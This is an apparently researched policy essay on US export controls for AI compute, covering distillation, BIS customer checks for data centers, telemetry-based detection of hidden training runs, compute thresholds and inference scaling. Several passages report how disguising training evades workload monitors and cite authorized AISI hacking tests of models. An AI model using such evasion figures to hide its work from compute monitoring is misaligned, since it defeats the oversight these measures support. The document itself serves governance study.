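Distillation is not itself illegal, and for now the main legal barrier to it is the contract between the model's developer and its customer. Reuters reported that OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. A developer that finds a breach can close the account at once, without waiting for a court or regulator to decide what counts as training.

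Contracts are a weak remedy. They bind only those who agreed to them, so a developer may have no contract claim against a company that bought its model's answers from somebody else. To win damages, the developer would have to show that a particular model learned from particular answers, and IBTimes UK notes that similar outputs alone don't prove this. An American developer that won might still struggle to collect from a company whose assets are in China.

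Relying on contracts also leaves national policy to companies with their own commercial interests. A developer may ban distillation to protect its market, whether or not the customer poses any danger, and the commerce ministry's complaint about unfair terms has some merit in such cases. Another developer might tolerate distillation to keep a large customer.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to go further in July 2026, writing that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property. Reuters reported that in talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against such distillation but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection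 of training data.

Adding a company to the Entity List would punish it without anyone counting operations, but it might not stop the distillation. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, and Anthropic still attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to it in the summer of 2026. The listing restricts exports to Zhipu, but BIS's older opinions on hosted software don't treat an answer from a model on an American server as an export.

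## Checking what rented computers are used for

Anthropic could count Zhipu's exchanges with Claude because it ran the model and received every request. A company that rents out chips learns much less about its customers' work, and the company that sold it the chips learns even less. BIS still expects both to find out who gets the computing power and, in some cases, what it is for.

### What a chip seller has to find out

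In a note to § 744.24, BIS explained how a seller can show that it didn't know a data center would supply restricted customers above the threshold. According to National Law Review, the seller has to obtain information about the checks the data center runs on its customers and be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

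The ownership question is broader than the license requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Suppose a Chinese fund owns 15 percent of a Singapore startup controlled by the startup's founders. The startup isn't a restricted customer, but the data center should still check for the stake, because a second investment could give the fund control.

If a data center can't or won't answer a seller's questions, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes the seller has knowledge, unless the seller resolves the red flag before shipping. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that sellers therefore can't treat missing customer information as evidence that they need no license.

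This presumption works better when a data center doesn't answer than when it lies. If the data center returned a complete but false list of customers, the seller's records would be in order, and BIS would have to show that something else had revealed the truth to the seller. A careful seller will compare the answers with facts it can check itself, such as company registers and the building's power supply.

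Many data center operators don't yet have the answers. *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes an analyst who said that confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian operators and that nobody had previously required them to identify their customers. An operator that honors these agreements could therefore lose its supply of chips.

Indirect access makes checking harder, because an operator may also need to know who its customers' clients are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that operators may have to amend their contracts with customers, and customers their contracts with their own clients. They would have little time to do this before the 17 February deadline.

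The analyst suggested a secure, confidential system for reporting to the authorities. This could also help a cloud company that doesn't want to show its customer list to a chipmaker that supplies its rivals. But Malaysia's planned disclosure law would send information to the Malaysian government, while BIS expects the seller to have it. A confidential system would satisfy § 744.24 only if BIS agreed to accept a government's confirmation in place of the data center's own records.

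### The 2025 red flags

BIS had already listed eleven warning signs in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it published on the same day as its policy statement on AI training. Several suggest that a buyer may exist only on paper. For example, it has almost no presence online, gives a law office as its address, or won't say where its parent company is. Others concern the data center, which may be unable to confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers it has ordered.

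Some of the flags are too broad to help a seller much. One applies to customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, and another to customers that did but have bought far more since. Together they cover almost every company that has expanded in AI over the past four years. The flags are more useful in combination. If a new company orders 2,000 servers, it may just be growing, but if the building they are meant for has no cooling, the company probably plans to send them somewhere else.

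BIS also recommended closer review of data centers with the infrastructure to run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips. Power capacity is a sensible check because a large power connection is hard to hide, and a seller can ask an independent auditor to inspect it. But for H100s, 10 megawatts is about ten times the power needed to reach the § 744.24 threshold, so a seller that examined only sites above 10 megawatts would miss data centers with several times the threshold.

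The guidance also suggests a statement for cloud providers to sign, but it is now out of date. The provider confirms that it isn't giving anyone access to advanced chips for *training* AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A provider that only runs a Chinese company's chatbot could truthfully sign this and still need a license under § 744.24. One of the red flags fits the new rule better because it applies whenever a cloud provider can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China, whatever those users do. Sellers that based their forms on the 2025 statement should now ask about all uses of computing power.

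### What a provider can observe

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer has, how they are connected and how long the customer has had them, because it needs this information for billing. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that a customer is much more likely to be planning a large training run if it asks for many chips joined by a high-bandwidth network. The provider can also use the rental period to check whether a run of a given size was possible.

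In 30 days, 757 H100s can perform at most about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations at 8-bit precision. A provider that rented them out for a month can therefore rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations on its machines without looking at what the customer did. It can't rule this out for a customer that rented 10,000 H100s for the same month, so it needs other evidence.

Some of that evidence is physical, such as a cluster's power use. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. They repeat this cycle about once a second, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls regularly. A chatbot service's power use lacks this regular cycle because requests arrive at irregular times and the mix of work changes with every token.

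A single chip also behaves differently in the two cases. After the forward and backward passes, training has a third step, in which the chip updates the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this step distinguishes training most clearly. They expect memory speed to limit the step, so that the chip does less arithmetic and its power use drops briefly.

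Other signals are less reliable. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) warned against assuming that training needs more precise numbers than inference, because developers have trained large models with 8-bit arithmetic. They saw more promise in checking whether the weights in a chip's memory keep changing, and estimated that such a method could be ready in less than three years.

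Not every provider has all this information. An operator that rents out only floor space and electricity doesn't run the software that reports how busy each chip is, but it can still measure power use and see how much data enters and leaves the building.

### How well classification works

In 2024, the Commerce Department was proposing that American cloud providers report large foreign training runs. At that time, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) still listed reliably classifying workloads from providers' data as an unsolved problem. Researchers have since made a lot of progress, mostly in 2026.

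In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature, memory use and the amount of data moving in and out. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop's graphics processor to the B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It also worked well on types of chip missing from the data used to build it, which matters to a provider that buys new hardware every year.

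When most customers aren't training models, even a small error rate produces many false flags. The classifier wrongly labeled about 3 percent of non-training jobs as training. If a provider checks 1,000 jobs and 50 are training runs, it would correctly flag about 49 and wrongly flag about 29. More than a third of its follow-up questions would go to customers who weren't training models.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured power from outside the chip, so they didn't have to trust readings that the operator's software could falsify. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. Someone would have to install such probes in the data center and protect them from tampering.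 The researchers have not yet shown that the method works on other chips.

A meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this only on simulated data, looking for the once-a-second cycle in a building's total power use. Their method found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Any other machine with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm. In the simulation, one job accounted for 90 percent of the computing load at its peak, so a Chinese tenant that rents a tenth of a shared building would be much harder to detect.

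All three studies included attempts to disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier identified only 43 to 87 percent of the hardest cases when it had not seen that kind of disguise before. Disguising training also slowed it by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result. That would be a burden for a company that rents foreign chips because it is short of computing power.

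Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to detect hidden training by checking whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. An inspector records the chip's electrical current during the declared work, then looks for later departures from that recording. The inspector therefore doesn't need examples of every way to hide training. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

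One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would still mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips. An inspector could reduce false alarms by reacting only when many chips raise an alarm together, since a large training run occupies thousands at once. A bigger weakness is that if training was running during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong. If the inspector instead forgets to record some of the permitted work, the mistake is obvious because the monitor raises constant alarms. Kimpson also used a model with only 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

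### When training looks like inference

These methods detect when a chip updates a model's weights, but much of the work in modern training happens on chips that never update weights. In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts at a task takes longer than the updates that follow, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from this kind of training.

During training, developers often use one group of chips to update a model's weights and another to run the model. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the system that trained the Beam model had up to 1,920 chips for updating the weights and 8,576 for running the model. More than four fifths of its chips were therefore doing inference. A classifier that examined each chip separately could label every one correctly and still lead a provider to think that the customer mainly runs a chatbot.

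A provider that looks at the whole system has more evidence of how its computers are being used. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with an ordinary service, where users send requests whenever they like and the model usually stays the same for a long time. In reinforcement learning, the training program starts the work in batches, returns to the same tasks repeatedly and keeps changing the model.

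The weight changes should be visible in network traffic, because the chips that generate the attempts need the new weights after each update. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at one byte each, every update sends about 100 gigabytes to each copy. A provider could notice these large, regular transfers even if it couldn't read them. It could also notice that a supposed chatbot service received hardly any requests from outside the building.

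Generating synthetic data leaves even fewer clues, because the model's weights stay the same throughout. A company that has a model write a trillion tokens of training text uses the chips in much the same way as one that has it summarize a trillion tokens of insurance claims. The two uses differ in what the company does with the text afterward, perhaps in another country, and measurements at the data center can't reveal that.

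Fine-tuning and other ways of adapting a finished model are also becoming more powerful. This is one reason *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects the distinction between training and inference to become less reliable. A service that adjusted its model's weights slightly after each day's conversations would be doing both.

### Encrypted and confidential work

Cloud providers can object that they aren't supposed to know what their customers do. Customers encrypt their data, and contracts often forbid the provider to look at it. Some chips also support confidential computing, which prevents even the machine's owner from reading data while the chip is processing it. A bank or hospital may refuse to use a cloud without these protections.

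One reply is that a provider can learn a lot about a calculation without seeing its contents. Encryption hides the contents but not the electricity the calculation uses. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings include no model weights, training data or program code. Reuel and colleagues noted that providers typically already collect many kinds of high-level data on customers and workloads, so most of the intrusion would come from using that data for a new purpose and sharing the results with a regulator.

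This reply is less convincing for very detailed measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. An auditor that recorded every chip's power use millions of times a second might therefore hold valuable secrets. Readings taken once a second, or from a meter for the whole building, should reveal much less. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one sample in 256, so an auditor has good reason to collect no more detail than the test needs.

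Providers could also ask customers to declare what they are using the computers for. Heim and colleagues suggested combining these declarations with automatic classification and following up when the classification is uncertain. Declarations take little effort and don't require anyone to open encrypted files. If a customer lies, the false statement is also on record, which makes a later claim of misunderstanding harder to believe.

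A more ambitious solution would use hardware to verify what a rented computer is doing. In remote attestation, secure hardware in the machine signs a report about the software the machine is running, using a key that the owner can't extract. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes adding meters that count a chip's activity, and using confidential computing to let customers prove particular facts about their work without revealing code or data. For example, a customer could prove that a job stayed below a certain number of operations.

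Such a system needs a good classifier, and Rahman and Tajdari list three further requirements: readings that the operator can't alter, a signed channel to carry them, and protection against someone replacing the monitoring software. These matter less when a provider is watching a tenant, because the provider controls the underlying machine, but they matter a great deal when BIS has to rely on the provider, which earns money from the tenant and may prefer not to find a problem. A meter owned by an outside inspector would avoid this conflict of interest, but the inspector would need access to a building in another country.

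### The evidence each kind of rule needs

| What the rule counts | What an enforcer has to establish | What a provider's records show | What is hardest to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power supplied | Which chips restricted customers can use, and who owns those customers | Chip types, quotas, connections between sites and contracts | Who is behind an intermediary |
| Training operations | All the counted operations behind one model, wherever they took place | The most that a customer could have performed on the provider's machines | How much of the work was training, and what happened elsewhere |
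| Purpose | What the work is for and who will use the result | At most, the type of work | What the customer intends, now and later |

A limit on computing power is the easiest of the three to enforce. A provider can calculate TPP from a list of chips, and an inspector can count the same chips on a visit. BIS could settle disputes over linked sites and combined customers by clarifying the rule in writing. Finding out who a customer really is takes more work, but banks have done similar checks for decades, and the evidence is in ordinary documents such as share registers.

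A count of operations depends much more on the developer, because only the developer knows which runs contributed to a model, how much synthetic data it used and what it did on other companies' machines. A regulator can still use a provider's records to detect a figure that is far too low. Suppose a developer declares 5 × 10²⁴ operations for a model but, according to its provider's records, rented 10,000 H100s for 90 days. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, those chips could have performed about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer might have used the rest for experiments or for serving customers, and the regulator could use workload classification to test that explanation.

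Enforcers of a rule about purpose have to rely mainly on documents and people, because contracts, emails and former employees can show that a model was meant for a military agency and power measurements can't. The 2026 studies distinguish training from inference but don't try to distinguish harmful inference from harmless inference. A provider can more easily check a narrow, declared purpose, such as the exemption for recommender systems, because it can at least ask for the program's design and confirm that nothing else runs on the same chips.

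Section 744.24 is partly a rule about purpose, because BIS also counts indirect access. If a Singapore company rents chips, the operator may need to know whether the company is training models and for whom. Classification can help show whether it is training models, but the operator depends on what the company is willing to say about whom they are for. BIS will therefore probably find violations by intermediaries much harder to prove than violations involving direct rentals.

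Classification could be more useful as a license condition. If BIS allowed a Chinese company to rent a large cluster only to run a chatbot, the company would already have declared its work, and an inspector could check the chips against a recording of that work, as Kimpson did. The method would first have to work on thousands of chips and much larger models. Even then, it might catch only training on the licensed chips. None of Kimpson's recordings included a model writing attempts for reinforcement learning, which can look much like a chatbot answering questions. BIS could therefore enforce a ban on training in the cluster more easily than a ban on using it to help train a model in China.

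## How well these choices limit model capabilities

Even a perfectly enforced BIS limit on computing would hold back Chinese AI only to the extent that computing determines what a model can do. Training compute predicts capability, but every year better methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given result. Extra inference can also replace some training, and a few hundred dollars' worth of inference is now enough for some dangerous tasks.

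### What training compute predicts

Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 study supplied the rules of thumb for counting operations, found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its training compute grows. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. With the best choice of model size and data, ten times as much compute reduced the loss by about 11 percent. Later researchers wrote the loss in terms of the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D:

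loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that remains no matter how large the model and its training data are. Researchers estimate E and the other constants by training many models. The two fractions shrink more slowly as N and D increase, so each further improvement takes more operations than the last.

A small drop in loss may bring a useful new skill or no visible change, so task scores are better evidence of capability. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by estimated training compute and found that the groups with more compute scored higher however many tokens the models used to answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a more controlled comparison, because the same company released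 both on the same day. The larger model took about nine times as many operations to train and scored higher at every reasoning setting.

Training compute is a weaker guide to capability when the models come from different companies or years. Caparelli Piochi points out in the 2026 conference poster *The Inference Gap* that DeepSeek's R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. OpenAI hasn't published o1's total, so nobody outside the company can say how many operations DeepSeek saved.

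### How fast better methods reduce the compute needed

Researchers describe this improvement as a gain in "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. If a new method lets a developer achieve with 10²⁵ operations what used to take 3 × 10²⁵, the effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

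*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, compares three estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and finds them almost identical. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a gain of about four times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put it at about three times. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher figure.

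| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for the operations needed to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3 times | 25 months |
| Amodei | About 4 times | 20 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | About 60 times | 7 months |

The agreement among the three lower figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei's figure was only a guess, and *The Price of Progress* measured efficiency in inference more than in training. It started from the price of running models on benchmarks, which fell by a factor of five to ten each year, and removed the effects of cheaper hardware and competition.

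MIRI compared the first model to reach each level of capability with later models that matched it using fewer operations. This gives a high figure if the first model was wasteful, as many observers believe Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were. The method is a poor measure of progress at the frontier, but export controls mostly concern companies that are catching up. A Chinese developer copying proven methods may well improve its efficiency more than threefold a year. The median of 16 is a safer guide than 60, because the higher figure depends on subjectively chosen weights.

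A company with little computing power may also gain less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient in a decade, and found that the gain might be only about 20 times at 10¹⁶ operations. Most of the improvement came from the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with scale. But 10¹⁶ operations is tiny, and the study doesn't establish that a developer limited to 10²⁵ benefits much less than one using 10²⁷. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also lacked the data to measure how progress depends on scale.

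Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Limiting compute can therefore slow a company's own research, but not its use of methods that others publish.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the main case for legal thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model. They argued that training compute correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it, and no other measure combines these advantages. They recommended it only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve tests and risk assessments. The test results would then determine any restrictions.

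In the July 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that the thresholds governments had chosen were shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly. One of the essay's examples was Falcon 180B, which much smaller models such as Llama 3 8B soon outperformed. Meta trained Llama on far more text, so the two models differ less in training compute than in size. By the usual formula, Llama still took only about a fifth as many operations as Falcon, or about 7 × 10²³ compared with 3.8 × 10²⁴.

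Hooker's criticism of fixed compute thresholds has held up well. The largest training runs now use around a hundred times as much compute as the EU's threshold, so the threshold no longer covers only a few exceptional models. R1 was also below it. Legislators have responded much as Heim and Koessler advised, by adding other tests, such as a developer's revenue or a model's capabilities.

Heim and Koessler considered replacing training compute with effective compute, which would in principle correct for better methods. But estimates of how fast methods improve are too far apart to put into law. After two years of progress, a run of 10²⁵ operations would count as 9 × 10²⁵ if methods become three times as efficient each year, and as 3.6 × 10²⁸ if they become 60 times as efficient each year.

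The filter argument also supports export controls less than it supports safety laws. If a harmless model exceeds the EU's threshold, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork, but a harmless project that exceeds the limit in § 744.24 may never start. BIS can correct such a mistake when it reviews a license application, but only if the operator applies and BIS can judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

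### How test-time computation improves results

In one long attempt, a model can use extra inference to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes. The gain from many separate attempts is easier to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 51 percent chance of solving it at least once in 14 attempts, and a 90 percent chance in 45. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognize the successful one. A hacker can tell when a password works, but a patient offered 45 diagnoses may not know which is right. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the task.

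The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published the most systematic experiments. Its researchers gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than usual (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). When a model's working text grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers to each task, and in half of the attempts the researchers told it whether each answer was correct.

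| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
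| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

Inference may still matter for software tasks despite the small gains, because the usual budgets were already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these tasks by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual small budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

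Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Submitting more answers raised the score by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. Even the 9.3-point gain reflects generous scoring, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct answer, including one the model later replaced with a wrong one.

In AISI's tests of hacking skills, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Returns therefore diminish, since each further gain of the same size requires doubling the budget again. But the starting cost was low enough to make several doublings affordable, and an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average.

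AISI also estimated the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. For the best recent models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this length from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones. Extra inference therefore increases a well-trained model's advantage and also helps a weaker model catch up.

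### Exchanging training for inference

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compares several techniques and estimates how much inference can make up for a shortage of training. As a rule of thumb, a developer could use a tenth of the training compute if it used somewhat more than ten times the inference. For tasks with easy and reliable checks, such as writing a program that must pass automatic tests, Villalobos and Atkinson thought a model could benefit from up to a million times more inference.

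Ruiloba Portilla's newer data give a similar rate. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens. Models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but the token counts give 14.)

Using more tokens to make up for less training may increase the number of operations by a smaller factor than the number of tokens, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If the models with less training had a third as many active parameters, 14 times as many tokens would take less than five times as many operations.

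*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested saved versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B, from different points in its training, which avoided comparing different developers' models. The researchers made each version reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to its answers. Later versions needed fewer words to solve the same number of math problems.

Developers can also plan for extra inference when they design a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds a term for repeated attempts, G / k^γ, to the loss formula, where k is the number of attempts. Each token takes about 2 × N × k operations for a model with N parameters, so a model with 10 billion parameters can make ten attempts with the compute that a model with 100 billion uses for one. A developer that expects to use many attempts should therefore train a smaller model on more text. Training compute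 is 6 × N × D, where D is the number of training tokens, so it could stay the same, and both designs would then fall on the same side of a training threshold.

Whether it is worthwhile to use less computation for training and more for each answer depends on how much the developer will use the model. Suppose it trains a model with 100 billion parameters using 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, and the weaker model needs 140,000 tokens for an answer that would otherwise take 10,000. Each answer then takes an extra 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, so the developer would have to produce about 3.5 billion answers to use up the operations it saved on training. A hacking group would never produce that many, although a popular chatbot could do so in days.

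Epoch AI notes that using more inference compute to make up for less training compute often works only within a few orders of magnitude, after which more inference adds little.

### Ord's argument and the replies

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) that the growth of inference could undermine laws based on training compute. His revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, appeared that October.

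Ord estimated that increasing inference compute tenfold can improve performance as much as increasing pre-training compute three to ten times. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, well below every main safety threshold, might therefore use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷, though Ord's estimate implies a range from about 8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁸. Nobody could afford this for every request, but someone could use it for a few important tasks.

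Ord expected chip export controls, customer checks and data center monitoring to become less effective, because many smaller data centers can share inference work. But using more inference would limit how many copies of a model a company could run. If each task took 100 times as much inference, the same chips could handle only 1 percent as many tasks.

Developers could also use inference during training by giving a model extra time to reason, training a new model to produce equally good answers without the extra time, and then repeating the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It searched thousands of possible moves, then trained its network to choose the moves that the search had favored. Its final rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Many language tasks, however, have no test as clear as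 winning a game of Go. Ord acknowledged in 2025 that no lab had been seen using this method successfully with language models.

Ruiloba Portilla used public benchmark data to test the argument about extra inference and found that it "does not completely break the thresholds". In every period, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training still scored higher at any given number of tokens. These findings make a jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ unlikely on most tasks. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) similarly argues from theory that exponentially growing inference would run into the same diminishing returns as training.

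However, Ruiloba Portilla's benchmark data don't cover repeated attempts with filtering, where Ord's argument is strongest, and many of the models' training totals are estimates. The project was also part of a fellowship at MIRI, which had an interest in showing that thresholds still work because it has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

Ruiloba Portilla found Ord's concern about inference during training harder to dismiss. The cost of reaching a given level of performance on one set of benchmarks had fallen by a median factor of 73 per year, which makes it much cheaper to generate good reasoning to train on. This shows that developers could afford such a process, but it doesn't show that they have one.

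Ord's claim that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently is also disputed. In OpenAI's chart for o1, using 100 times more compute for inference raised a math score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replied that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and that a few points on a chart can't support a strong conclusion.

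Ord's suggestions included adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to reason at length, and testing what models can do with a large inference budget. He did not recommend abandoning thresholds. Caparelli Piochi goes further, writing that the way companies deploy models has "superseded" training-centered governance, and proposes that developers declare the most reasoning a model can use and test it at that level. The proposal is sensible, but "superseded" is too strong, because R1's performance came from reinforcement learning as well as long answers, and a better-trained model still gets more from the same inference.

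### Serious results from small budgets

The hacking tests that AISI published in December 2026 are the clearest case of a finished model doing a great deal with little computing. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no intentional way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A typical attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest attempt cost about $50.

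OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size. If it uses a trillion parameters for each token, 73.1 million tokens take about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. That is less than a millionth of a training run of 10²⁷ operations, and too little for any threshold meant for training runs to detect.

The test was easier than attacking a well-defended company. AISI had turned off safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems directly. But the models started without a password and invented new techniques to get through. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so cheap inference was enough only for a more capable model.

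Anthropic described a more expensive example in July 2026 in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, although experts had examined the design for two years. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model usage. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour for each H100, $100,000 would rent about 670 chips for 60 hours, fewer than the 757 that § 744.24 allows.

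Finding the weakness in HAWK before anyone deployed it was useful. But a government that found such a weakness in a system already in use could keep it secret and use it to read or forge other people's messages.

### Limiting capacity but not access

Section 744.24 limits how many such tasks a restricted customer can do at once, but does little to stop it from doing one. By the earlier cautious estimate, 757 H100s running the hypothetical model could process 26 billion tokens a day, enough for about 350 attempts as long as a typical one on Zero Energy. With a model ten times larger, they could still run about 35. The cluster that ByteDance reportedly planned to use in Malaysia could run roughly a hundred times as many attempts as the 757 H100s, but that difference matters little to a customer trying to break into one ministry or find one weakness in widely used software.

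The limit will also allow more inference as chips improve. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a restricted customer's chips improve in the same way, a fixed amount of TPP will support almost 1.8 times as much agent work after a year.

A restricted customer also needs a model good enough for the task. American developers can refuse to provide one, but their refusal stops being effective once an open model is equally good. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports AISI's view that open models may reach comparable hacking ability in 2027. A limit on computing power can delay this if it slows the training of the next Chinese model, but it can't recall a model that has already been released.

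### Have chip controls held Chinese developers back?

Chinese developers have often called a shortage of chips a serious problem. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to using fewer training operations than the leading closed models. This is stronger evidence than a general complaint because DeepSeek admitted a weakness in its own product and said it planned to fix it with more pre-training.

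The available compute figures are consistent with these statements. Training DeepSeek's R1 took less than a hundredth of the operations that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, which xAI released six months later. DeepSeek and xAI made different choices, so export controls can't explain the whole difference. ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign chips provide a third of China's computing power for the most advanced training, which also suggests that Chinese companies couldn't get enough at home.

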